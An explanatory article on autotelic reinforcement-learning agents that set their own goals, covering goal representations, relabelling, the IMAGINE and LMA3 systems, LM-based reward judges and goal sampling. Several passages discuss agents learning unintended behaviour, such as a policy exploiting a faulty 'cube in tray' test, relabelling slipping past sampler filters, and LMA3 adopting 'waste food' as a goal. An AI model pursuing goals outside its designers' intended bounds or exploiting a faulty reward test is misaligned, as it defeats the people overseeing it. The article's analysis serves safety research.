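# Autotelic agents: AI systems that invent and pursue their own goals

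## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

An autotelic agent is a learning system that chooses the goals it trains on. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). In most machine learning, an engineer chooses the goal and writes the signal that separates success from failure. More autonomous versions of autotelic agents also invent their goals and judge whether they have reached them. The idea grew out of developmental robotics, which builds robots partly to model how children learn. Researchers in that field wanted machines that could acquire many skills without anyone listing them beforehand. Others have since applied the idea to simulated worlds, physical robots and language models.

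In this literature, words such as "choose", "judge" and "pursue" are shorthand for what the components of a program do. One component outputs a goal and another outputs a number. The definition does not require awareness or desire.

### From one reward to many goals

Most autotelic agents use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, the *agent*, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and arrives in a new state. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the function that picks the next action from the current state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one attempt of limited length, after which the environment resets.

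Researchers usually write this as a Markov decision process with five parts, {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. S and A are the possible states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state after an action, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and R is the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent maximises a discounted sum,

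$$\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,R(s_{i-1},a_i,s_i),$$

where γ, a constant of at most 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Purpose enters this scheme only through R. The other four parts describe a world and what the agent can do in it, and leave open what it should do.

A single reward function gives an agent a single purpose, which is limiting when the right action depends on the goal. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot. Turning on the oven should be rewarded when the robot is preparing food, but penalized when it is making the house safe for a tenant who is leaving for the weekend. Multi-goal reinforcement learning handles this by replacing the single reward function R with a family of reward functions, one for each goal, while the world stays the same. The policy takes the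 current goal as an input along with the state, and is called a *goal-conditioned policy*. Work on single agents with many goals goes back at least to Kaelbling in 1993, and in 2015 Schaul and colleagues showed that one network could apply what it learned on some goals to new ones. In the standard version, though, engineers still choose the set of goals and supply the reward for each.

### A goal as a description and a test

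Later work on autotelic agents builds on the definition of a goal in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020; final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2022). They define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of what the agent should bring about, in a form that the policy can take as input, and R_g is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. They adapted this from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as a mental representation of some future object that an organism commits itself to approach or avoid. The machine version drops the restriction to living things but still treats a goal as a representation of something in the future that changes behaviour.

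A goal's representation z_g and reward function R_g can take different forms. For a robot arm, z_g may be a set of target coordinates for a block, and R_g is 1 when the block is within a small distance ε of them and 0 otherwise. The representation can also be a sentence such as "grow any blue object", with a yes/no classifier as R_g. Or it can be a list of weights β over several objectives, with the weighted sum Σ βᵢRᵢ(s) as the reward.

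A goal's description may not match the test for whether the goal has been achieved. For example, a system may describe a goal as "cube in the tray" but use a faulty test that gives a reward whenever the cube hovers above the tray. The policy is trained on that reward, so it learns to hold the cube there instead of putting it in the tray.

There are also limits on what a test can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference it induces among policies. The paper then recalls a 2021 proof by Abel and others that no Markov reward function can represent some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In those cases, no way of assigning numbers to single steps makes every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one.

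For example, an agent might alternate between a red room and a blue room whatever it does, pressing a left or right button in each. Its designers accept any policy that presses the same button in both rooms. If the agent starts in the red room, a policy that presses x in red and y in blue has a value proportional to r_red(x) + γ·r_blue(y). The values of the two acceptable policies (left-left and right-right) have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones (left-right and right-left), because both sums contain the same four terms. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the unacceptable ones. This kind of reward cannot express the designers' rule, even though the rule is clear.

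Every system that Colas and colleagues surveyed has nearly the same limit. Each pursues goals whose completion can be judged from a single state, so "jump twice" can be a goal only if the designers add some record of the past to the state. Richer goal languages exist, such as temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events. Anyone who wants to set limits on a self-directed agent therefore has to check that its goal language can express them.

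### Learning without an outside reward

Autotelic learning removes the reward function R from the multi-goal setting, which leaves a world without a task, {S, A, T, ρ₀}. Colas and colleagues call the resulting challenge the intrinsically motivated skills acquisition problem. The agent must build a repertoire of skills, each consisting of a goal and a policy that reaches it, without being given the goals. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same setting as a "rewardless" decision process, in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching goals it set itself.

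A system that fully solves this problem must learn four things besides its policy. It must learn to represent goals by turning outcomes into compact descriptions. It must learn which descriptions represent valid goals, since a random string of numbers may correspond to nothing in the world. The set of valid goals is its *goal space*. It must learn a *goal sampler*, a rule that picks the next goal to practise. Finally, it must learn to score its own attempts, which gives it a *self-computed reward*.

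Few systems do all of this. Colas and colleagues call an architecture autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers supply the representation, the goal space and the scoring. Of the 27 systems in their table, 12 rely on engineers for both the goal descriptions and the reward functions, nine learn the descriptions but are given the reward function, and only six learn both. The agents that Nisioti and colleagues trained also count as autotelic, though they draw goals at random from a fixed list. The label therefore covers everything from systems that pick randomly from an engineer's list to systems that invent a problem and score their own solutions, so one can infer very little from it alone about where a system's goals might lead.

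The survey presents the training procedure as a short algorithm. As an example, a simulated robot arm might work at a table with one cube, a tray and a high shelf, and its goal space might contain three goals: "gripper touches cube", "cube in tray" and "cube on shelf". Each pass through the algorithm's loop runs as follows.

1. *Observe.* The environment resets, and the agent reads the starting state: arm at rest, cube on the table.
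2. *Sample a goal.* The sampler draws "cube on shelf".
3. *Act.* The policy, with that goal as input, controls the arm for one episode. It is still clumsy. The arm grips the cube, carries it towards the shelf, and drops it into the tray on the way.
4. *Store.* The agent saves each step as a triple of state, action and next state. It saves no reward, because the reward for a step depends on which goal one has in mind.
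5. *Relabel.* The agent takes a batch of saved steps from memory and attaches a goal to each, and this need not be the goal it was pursuing at the time.
6. *Score.* The agent's own reward function computes a reward for every step under the goal now attached to it.
7. *Update the policy.* An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy on these scored steps.
8. *Update the goal components.* The agent revises its goal representations, its reward function and its sampler, to the extent that its design lets it learn them.

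*Relabelling* is the least intuitive step and accounts for much of the method's efficiency. Measured against "cube on shelf" the episode above was a total failure, and an algorithm that looked only at that goal would learn almost nothing from it. The same steps look different under the other two goals:

| Step | Reward for "cube on shelf" | Reward for "gripper touches cube" | Reward for "cube in tray" |
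|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves to the cube and grips it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm lifts the cube and swings over the tray | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gripper opens, cube falls into the tray | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relabelling turns the failed attempt at the shelf into a successful demonstration of putting the cube in the tray. The policy update then makes those actions more likely the next time "cube in tray" is the goal. The sampler's choice of goals may also change. If the arm now touches the cube every time, never reaches the shelf, and has recently gone from rare to frequent success with the tray, a sampler that favours goals whose success rate is changing will pick the tray again.

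Relabelling matters for safety because it also teaches the agent to produce outcomes it never aimed for, provided its goal space can describe them. Suppose the designers include "cube on floor" in the goal space but set the sampler never to choose it. Whenever the agent accidentally drops the cube, relabelling can still turn the drop into training data for putting the cube on the floor, unless the designers filter that step too.

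### Play, curiosity and competence

The idea of autotelic agents has its roots in the observation that children do a great deal without being paid or told to. They explore, stumble on an effect, and then try to bring it about again. Psychologists call this drive intrinsic motivation, and Berlyne was writing about curiosity and exploration in these terms in the 1960s. From 2007 onwards, Oudeyer, Kaplan, Baranes and others in developmental robotics turned it into algorithms for robots that choose their own targets for practice. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) gives an early definition of autotelic learning, which covers generating, selecting and ordering one's own learning goals, along with the experiments one runs on them. These first systems stored libraries of behaviours and their outcomes, but they handled raw images badly and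 generalised little. Goal-conditioned neural networks largely overcame these limits, and the survey by Colas and colleagues describes how the two approaches merged.

A parallel line of work uses the same vocabulary for something else. Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent could reward itself for what it failed to predict, and many curiosity methods since then have rewarded surprise, novelty or improving predictions. Colas and colleagues call these motivations knowledge-based, and contrast them with competence-based ones, which reward an agent for reaching a goal it set. With the cube, a knowledge-based agent earns reward when the cube lands somewhere it did not expect, and a competence-based agent earns it when the cube lands where it was aiming. The survey does not count the knowledge-based agent as autotelic because it has no goal, although its behaviour may look purposeful. Researchers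 first rewarded progress in prediction, and in 2007 Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested rewarding progress in competence as well.

### Which part is the "self"

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward function belongs to the environment. Nisioti and colleagues instead place the reward function, and the mechanism that samples goals, inside the autotelic agent. Whether a goal counts as self-set therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, and that boundary can vary.

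Colas and colleagues use Agent57, a 2020 system for playing Atari games, to show that whether a system is autotelic can depend on what one counts as part of the agent. At the start of each episode, Agent57 selects a parameter that sets the balance between reward from the game and an internal reward for exploring. Its developers presented this mechanism as a way of shaping the reward, separate from the agent, and did not speak of goals. But the parameter can be read as a goal description, and the resulting mixture of rewards as its achievement function. If one also counts the selection mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. An engineer can make many systems with external goals autotelic in the same way, by moving the goal generator inside the agent.

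*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on prior choices that the system itself does not determine. The boundary between nearly any agent and its environment can plausibly be drawn in several places, and whether an action originates in the system can depend on which variables the causal model includes.

The phrase "sets its own goals" still has meaning, because several facts hold wherever one draws the agent's boundary: which component produces the goals, what information it uses, who can edit it, and whether anything prompts it. Two experiments with language models differ on the last point. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, whose program includes a stage at which it must propose a task for itself or rework one from the user.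 Nachkov and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation and the system prompt still constrain such goals, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". Eko, the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), receives no prompt to generate tasks, create or play, and the experimenters watch whether it does so anyway. Both agents may pursue tasks no user requested, but Nachkov's agent does so because of a programmed step, which anyone who wants the behaviour to stop can delete.

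### Two questions and four places for a bound

Two questions about these systems matter most for safety. The first is whether their goals stay within the *intended bounds*, the set of goals that the designers and the people affected would accept the system pursuing. The second is how training on self-set goals affects *goal stability*, which is whether a system keeps pursuing the same goals over time, under pressure and through further training.

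*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent that decided everything alone, without constraint or regard for human needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". It proposes a weaker autonomy modelled on guided play, in which a child picks what to do while an adult steers. The agent still sets its own goals, but people influence how it represents or samples them. Designers can place limits at four points in the training loop.

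The most common limit on an agent's goals is the goal space: most of the systems that Colas and colleagues reviewed draw goals from a fixed region, such as the positions inside a maze or the block positions within a gripper's reach. Such an agent cannot set itself a goal outside the region, which limits what it can learn. This is why Colas and colleagues regard such spaces as falling short of the full problem, and why systems that compose new goals in language attract so much interest. Limiting an agent's goals also does not limit its side effects, since a robot arm reaching for a shelf may still knock a cube to the floor.

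Designers can instead leave the space wide and control the sampler by filtering its proposals, weighting them, or letting a person nudge them. This is flexible, but relabelling can get around it, as in the dropped cube example, and the influence may not last. When Nachkov and colleagues told their agent which kinds of task to prefer, it adjusted its choice in the next run, but it did not save the feedback to its long-term memory, and the effect soon disappeared.

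A third option is to use the reward function, either by giving no reward for unwanted outcomes or by subtracting reward for them. The two-room example shows that a reward function cannot express some rules. A badly chosen correction can also distort behaviour that was fine before. Abel and Ho discuss a classic result by Ng and colleagues on shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. They illustrate it with a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but feels no loss when she slows down. Her best strategy is to slow down and then improve, over and over. The extra reward is safe in general only if it takes the form of a difference between the values of two states, so that going backwards loses exactly the reward gained by going forwards. Where the agent learns its own reward function, designers do not directly control what it rewards.

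Finally, designers can limit an agent through its environment. A simulator, a restricted set of tools or a fenced-off workspace limits what the agent can do whatever its goal, so it also covers side effects that the other limits miss. It is also the only limit that does not depend on anything the agent has learned. But it works only while the agent stays inside that environment, and the agent keeps the skills it learned in simulation when someone installs its policy in a real machine.

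An autotelic agent changes its goal every episode by design, so switching from "cube in tray" to "cube on shelf" is not a goal stability problem. Goal stability is a concern in the last step of the loop, where the agent revises its representations, scoring and sampler. If a learned classifier gradually comes to accept a cube that leans on the rim of the tray, the agent pursues a different goal under the same description, "cube in tray". The formalism doesn't settle whether such an agent also develops a lasting goal of its own, beyond the goals it takes as input each episode.

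### Why evaluation is hard

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is easy to evaluate by running it on its task and adding up the reward. An autotelic agent is harder to evaluate because it has no single task, and the range of things it might learn to do can grow too large for the experimenter to list. Colas and colleagues compare the difficulty to judging image generators, where quality depends partly on what people find interesting. Ideally, they would have people interact with a trained agent, set it goals and find out what it is good at.

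They also list quantitative proxies. Experimenters can measure how much of the state space an agent visits, or its success on goals kept out of training. They can let it explore freely, then give it an outside task and compare it with a specialist. They can add distractions or impossible goals to the environment and see how well it copes, or inspect its internals, for example to see whether its goal generator produces anything unlike its past experience. Each proxy has a bias. A test on held-out goals, for instance, reflects what the experimenter thought relevant. Nisioti and colleagues worked around the problem by letting their agents set their own goals in training and assigning the goals themselves in evaluation. Nachkov and colleagues, working with a language model, reported only qualitative observations and called the evaluation of agents that generate their own tasks an open challenge.

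Most of these proxies measure competence, meaning how many things an agent can do and how well. An agent could score highly on them even if it spent its training on goals its designers would have vetoed, because a test with assigned goals doesn't show which goals the agent chose for itself. Inspecting the goal generator comes closest to showing this, but the survey uses it to judge whether the goals are new, not whether anyone would object to them. To check goals against the intended bounds, researchers need a log of the goals the agent set during training and people to read it.

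## Imagining goals in language: IMAGINE and LMA3

Autotelic agents that draw goals from a fixed list, or from a learned model of images they have already seen, rarely aim at anything new. Language makes new goals easier to form, because known words can be combined to describe something that has never happened. IMAGINE (2020) formed new goals by swapping words between sentences it received from a simulated partner, while LMA3 (2023) used ChatGPT to generate them. Both systems ran in worlds small enough for the experimenters to list or count the goals the agents came up with.

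### A partner who describes and never instructs

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, took the idea for IMAGINE from child psychology. Piaget had observed that young children narrate what they are doing. Vygotsky later argued that children also use this speech to form new plans, and do so more when a task is hard.

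IMAGINE places its agent in Playground, a flat simulated square where the agent moves a hand and can grip and carry objects. Each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and food and water. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. At the start, the agent knows none of this and has no language.

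The agent in IMAGINE has a *social partner*, a hand-written program that plays the part of a parent but never gives instructions or rewards. Before each episode the agent announces its goal, and the partner sets up a scene in which that goal is possible, with some other objects as distractions. After the episode the partner outputs every sentence in its repertoire that is true of the final scene, such as "you grasp red door". The agent removes the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its known goals.

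The agent builds its own reward function from these descriptions. Each sentence the partner outputs becomes a positive example for the final scene, and each sentence the agent already knows but the partner left out becomes a negative one. The agent uses these examples to train a classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true of a scene. The negative examples are reliable only if the partner describes everything that happened, which would be hard for a human parent. Colas and colleagues therefore also tried a partner that gave only one positive and one negative description per episode. Agents that imagined goals with this sparser feedback did about as well on unfamiliar goals as agents that had full feedback but did not imagine goals.

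### Swapping words

IMAGINE invents goals by finding pairs of known sentences that differ by one word and treating the two differing words as interchangeable, regardless of their meaning. If the known sentences include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", IMAGINE can replace "grasp" with "grow" in "grasp green tree" to produce the goal "grow green tree".

Playground has 256 achievable goals. The partner describes 192 of them, and the experimenters kept the other 64 for testing. From the 192 sentences, the rule produces 136 new ones:

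| Kind of imagined sentence | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, and among the test goals | 56 | "grow any plant" |
| Understandable, but impossible in Playground | 56 | "grow red lamp" |
| Scrambled directions | 12 | "go center top" |
| Ungrammatical | 12 | "grasp red blue thing" |

About 82% of the imagined goals made sense to a human reader, and 41% were achievable. Colas and colleagues give the achievable share as 45%, the figure you get by leaving out the twelve ungrammatical sentences. The rule missed eight test goals, all containing the word "flower", which the agent could not swap in because its partner never used it.

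Once imagining starts, the agent is equally likely to draw its goal from the known sentences or the imagined ones. If it draws evenly within each group, about 30% of episodes go to goals that are impossible to achieve. Colas and colleagues suggested choosing goals by learning progress instead, and *MAGELLAN* (2025) later did this with a language model as the agent.

Even with this waste, imagining helped. On goals the partner had described, agents succeeded in about 95% of attempts in new scenes. On the 64 goals it never described, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't, averaged over ten runs each. The plant goals show where the difference came from. The partner describes growing animals but never growing plants. Before it starts imagining goals, an agent asked to grow a plant brings it food or water equally often, as it would for an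 animal. After it begins to set itself goals such as "grow green tree", it brings water more often, because its classifier outputs a reward only when the plant has grown. The classifier can do this without ever receiving a description of a growing plant because, for "grow" goals, it relies mostly on the change in an object's size.

This only works if the classifier generalizes to sentences it was never trained on, which it did only partly. In a separate test on 50,000 stored trajectories, it reached an F1 score of 0.98 on described goals but only 0.64 on undescribed ones. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) The benefit of imagining also depended on the policy's design. Both the policy and the classifier handled each object separately with the same small network, so a skill learned on one object could carry over to others. With a policy that processed the whole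 scene at once, success on the undescribed goals was 15% with imagining and 17% without.

Colas and colleagues also varied which goals the agents imagined. An idealised version that imagined only the 64 test goals did no better on them than the word-swapping rule, so the proportion of impossible goals that the rule produced did little harm. When they added a random string of words for every sentence outside the test set, the improvement over agents without imagination was no longer statistically significant. Randomly dropping half of the imagined goals preserved most of the benefit, and performance also rose on the dropped goals.

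Imagining goals also changed how the agents explored. The experimenters counted how often an agent did things that would look purposeful to an observer, whether or not the agent was aiming at them. Agents that imagined goals did more of these things, including some that could never work, such as carrying food to a piece of furniture. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll. The idealised version, which never imagined growing a lamp, showed no such increase.

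The vocabulary and the swapping rule limited the agent. It was not limited to what the partner chose to describe, since it went on to practise growing plants, which the partner never mentioned. Because the vocabulary and the rule make the goal space closed, Colas and colleagues could print every sentence the agent would ever imagine in a single table, and anyone who objected to one could have deleted it beforehand.

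### Replacing the partner with a language model

The word-swapping rule does not scale well, because it can only recombine words the partner has already supplied. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, proposed moving to text worlds, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. A goal in words can then be checked against observations in words, without connecting language to images. They expected such worlds to have too many possible goals for an agent to practise with limited training. As one remedy, they suggested giving the agent a pretrained language model, which they regarded as a store of a culture's accumulated common sense.

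In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built a system on this idea called LMA3, for Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent. They argue that people pick up most of their goals from other people, so an agent that learns alone has no reason to arrive at goals that people care about. Having the agent learn directly from humans would take up too much of people's time. They therefore used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT as what they call a crude model of human interests, biases and common sense.

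LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in one kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent has 25 steps per episode and at each step picks one of the 30 to 50 commands that make sense. Every episode starts from the same state, and the same commands always have the same effects. The system uses ChatGPT for three jobs.

After each episode, ChatGPT acts as the *relabeller*. It receives the log of actions and observations and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them, with the step at which it achieved each one. These can include accidental outcomes. In one worked example from the prompt, the player walks into a corridor and the game's description includes an empty key holder. The sample answer lists this as the goal "find out whether the keyholder has something on it".

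The *reward function* is a second call with a different prompt. ChatGPT receives the same log and a list of goals, and outputs whether and when the agent reached each one. The list contains the goal the agent was pursuing, any subgoals, and every goal the relabeller has just generated, so this call also checks the relabeller's output.

In the *goal generator*, ChatGPT receives the log of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a new goal and two to four subgoals taken from the list. One proposed goal was to put together a meal of a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. Its subgoals were to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven, and place both on the chair.

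The generator needs a stock of mastered goals to combine, so it stays off at first. The agent acts at random in the first episode. For the next 4,000 episodes, it samples its goals uniformly from those that the relabeller has described and the reward function has confirmed, which lets it begin with simple ones. After that, the generator supplies the goals.

The skill-learning component is very simple. For each goal description, the agent stores the shortest sequence of commands it has found that achieves the goal. To pursue a composite goal, it plays the stored sequences for the subgoals in order. One time in five, it cuts off the last sequence at a random point. When the stored commands run out, it tries random ones, favouring those it has rarely used. The method uses no neural network to learn skills, and it would fail in a kitchen that changed between episodes. Colas and colleagues accepted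 this limitation to save money. Their experiments took about 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, costing about $4,400, and they estimated that training a policy that generalises well in complex worlds would need about a hundred times as many episodes.

The agent saves the commands up to the step the relabeller gives, so a wrong step number puts the wrong sequence in this store. One sample answer in the prompt wrongly says the player cuts a potato at step 84, when the log shows the player picking it up at step 84 and cutting it at step 85. A sequence saved up to step 84 would end with the player holding a whole potato.

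### What the agent found in the kitchen

In 10,000 episodes LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. This figure counts wordings, so "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" are two goals. To get closer to kinds of behaviour, Colas and colleagues took the first word of each goal, usually a verb, and applied a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

$$D^q=\Big(\sum_{s} p_s^{\,q}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

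Here p_s is the share of goals that begin with verb s. With q = 0 the formula counts the verbs, and as q approaches 1 it gives more weight to the common ones. If 97 of 100 goals begin with "cook" and three other verbs appear once each, the result is 4 at q = 0 and about 1.2 as q approaches 1. By these measures LMA3 also found more varied goals than the versions with parts removed.

The experimenters also tested whether the agent learned anything people would care about. They wrote 69 test goals by combining the game's actions with its objects ("slice the red apple", "open the fridge") and adding the recipe from the cookbook in the kitchen. LMA3 never received this list. A comparison agent trained on exactly these goals, with perfect descriptions of what it had achieved. During training, most versions of LMA3 reached a large fraction of the goals. After training, Colas and colleagues searched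 each agent's stored sequences with a hand-coded checker and found sequences that achieved 96% to 99% of the goals, depending on the version, compared with 100% for the comparison agent. ChatGPT had sometimes described these achievements as something else.

That result is weaker evidence for human-relevant goals than it looks. Colas and colleagues call the test a minimal requirement, and the test goals mostly just list what can be done in the kitchen. The version without the goal generator scored 98%, the same as the full system. Colas and colleagues did not test an agent that only acts at random, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from ChatGPT's guidance about what matters and how much from spending 10,000 episodes in one small room. They also did not ask people to rate the goals, although they recommend this for future studies.

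Removing parts of the system had clearer effects on the variety of goals. Switching on the goal generator at episode 4,000 raised variety only slightly, while removing step-by-step reasoning from the prompts reduced it sharply. The largest lasting gain came from changing the relabeller's prompt. Colas and colleagues replaced the basic prompt's eleven plain sample descriptions, such as "open the trash can" or "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time" and "open three containers". The agent then found more goals with a wider range of verbs, and a larger share of its goals combined several actions. Its goals also referred slightly more often to categories such as "ingredient" rather than to particular objects.

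A dozen example phrases, which a person could write in a few minutes, shifted the whole distribution of goals. This makes them an easy and effective way to steer an agent, but their wording can also limit its goals in ways nobody intended.

The generator produced little variety. Nearly all of its composite goals were recipes that varied in their ingredients or in some property, such as being vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen environment, which lends itself to cooking goals. Most of the variety came from the relabeller, which described what the agent had happened to do.

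### How many of the rewards are deserved

An agent that judges its own success can be wrong, and LMA3 is one of the few early systems for which the experimenters measured how often. They labelled 100 trajectories by hand, 56 as successes and 44 as failures, and compared their labels with ChatGPT's judgments. ChatGPT missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes.

A 9% error rate sounds tolerable, but what matters for learning is the share of rewarded attempts that truly succeeded, and that depends on how often the agent succeeds at all. If p is the true success rate for a goal, then

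$$P(\text{reached}\mid\text{rewarded})=\frac{0.91\,p}{0.91\,p+0.09\,(1-p)}.$$

For 1,000 attempts at a goal, this gives:

| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 455 of 500 | 45 of 500 | 91% |
| 10% | 91 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 53% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 89 of 990 | 9% |

An agent's rewards are mostly right when it attempts something it can already do, but at the edge of its ability, most of its rewards may be for failures. An autotelic agent is supposed to spend its time at that edge, and *SAC-GLAM* (2024), a step towards language-model agents that set their own goals, notes that failures can outnumber successes in this kind of learning.

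The calculation assumes that ChatGPT is equally reliable on every goal, which is unlikely, since "open the fridge" is easier to check than "tidy up the kitchen". The 9% rate is also uncertain. It represents four trajectories out of 44 failures, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 21%, so the share of deserved rewards at a 10% success rate could be anything from a third to almost three quarters.

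LMA3 is partly protected from false rewards, because many of its verdicts concern goals that the relabeller has just labelled as achieved in the log. Most of those labels are presumably correct, so the verdicts fall near the top of the table. The goals proposed by the generator are more exposed to false rewards. The simple skill learner cannot average out a false reward, so one wrong verdict is enough to store a sequence under the wrong description. Since the agent keeps the shortest sequence, a short one that failed would replace a longer one that succeeded.

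Other experiments suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), experimenters corrupted the rewards of an agent that used relabelling. Its performance fell sharply as they marked more failures as successes, but much less when they marked successes as failures. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that simulated false positive rewards for following instructions made an agent perform worse than it did without such rewards. However, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes agents trained only on the judgements of an imperfect model that reads images and text. Their true performance kept rising along with the model's scores, with a steady gap between the two. The experimenters saw no sign of agents exploiting the model's errors, at least within their training budget.

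Better models still have this problem. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a vision-language model judging whether software agents had completed their tasks approved 15.4% of failures on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. These tasks are harder to check than a log of kitchen commands. On OSWorld, the judge recognised 75% of true successes. At those rates, if an agent reaches a goal one time in ten, only about 23% of its rewards for that goal would be deserved. The VeriCUA system, which inspects the application before it decides and may abstain, reduced the share of failures approved on AndroidWorld to 7.7%.

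Other remedies need fewer resources. *VLAW* (2026), a training method for robots, found that a model asked for a plain yes or no was "overly optimistic", so it accepted a success only when the probability of "yes" passed a threshold. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabelled failed runs of language-model agents and required a second model, from a different developer, to confirm each new description. Together with a filter for badly flawed runs, this raised the share of correct descriptions from 94.1% to 97.1%. LMA3 used the same ChatGPT model to relabel and to check the relabelling. Ding argues that repeated calls to one model are not really independent, and in his tests two different models did slightly better than one model used twice.

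Human labels can also be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that an existing benchmark's human annotators had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures.

### Human-like goals and goals people would approve of

Colas and colleagues list "waste food" among the goals that LMA3 discovered. They give it as an example of the agent's more abstract phrasing, next to "wield the knife" and "refrigerate the yellow apple", and don't comment on its content.

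The goal "waste food" follows naturally from the design. A language model trained on human writing has learned what people do and how they talk about it, including things they do but regret or condemn. A person might well describe binning a good potato as wasting food, so ChatGPT worked as intended as a stand-in for human interests. The relabeller is prompted for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" and the generator for goals that are new, interesting or creative. Neither prompt covers whether anyone would want the goal achieved, and the reward function checks only whether it was.

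One might want a proxy for human interests to propose *human-like* goals, the kind a person might set, or *human-approved* goals, the kind that the people affected would accept. The intended bounds of a system concern approval, and whether a goal is human-like is a poor guide to whether people would approve of it. Hardly anyone would object to IMAGINE's "grow red lamp", although an adult would not try it, while many people would object to "waste food", which is recognisably human.

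In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them, many about throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. They translated each game into a small program that computes a score, trained a model to tell these programs from corrupted copies, and searched for new programs that the model rated highly. A hundred other people then rated human-made and generated games on seven qualities, including fun, creativity and how human they seemed. Generated games that were similar in type to a human-made one did as well as the human-made games on all seven. This is good evidence that a machine can propose goals like ours, but it leaves open whether parents would want the games played in their own child's bedroom, because the raters judged them only as games.

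LMA3 never prompted ChatGPT to judge whether people would approve of a goal, so anything the model knew about this had no effect on which goals the agent practised. A good enough language model could arguably do this, since human writing is full of judgements about what people should and shouldn't do. ChatGPT could very likely have said in 2023 that wasting food is bad. Adding the prompt would be easy, but it would have to check the relabeller's output as well as the generator's. "Waste food" seems to have entered through the relabeller, so a rule-based filter on proposed goals would miss it, as with the dropped cube. LMA3 also turns the relabeller's descriptions into goals, so once "waste food" was in its collection, the agent would have been as likely to practise it during the start-up phase as any other goal there.

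## Choosing which goal to practise: MAGELLAN

An agent with thousands of goals cannot practise them all equally often. In IMAGINE, many episodes already went to impossible goals, and larger goal spaces can waste even more practice, because most combinations of words describe something the world does not allow. The agent can already reach some of the possible goals, and others are still too hard for it. The goal sampler has to find the goals that practice would help with now, and these change as the agent learns.

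Ideally, the sampler would choose the goal whose success rate would rise most with more practice. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most methods assume that the agent will keep improving on goals where it has recently improved. Researchers call this recent improvement *learning progress*. It is close to zero for a goal the agent has mastered, because the success rate has no room to rise, and for an impossible goal, because the success rate stays at zero.

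Other samplers favour goals of medium difficulty, which the agent reaches about half the time. If one such goal is to call a coin toss correctly, the agent will succeed half the time however long it practises. These samplers will keep choosing that goal, while one that follows learning progress will drop it. Many methods for training language models choose practice problems by a signal close to difficulty. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes them as estimating which prompts are informative and sampling those more often. If answers are marked right or wrong, the reward has a variance of p(1 − p) at success rate p, which peaks at 50%. A prompt that the grader marks at random would also have high variance.

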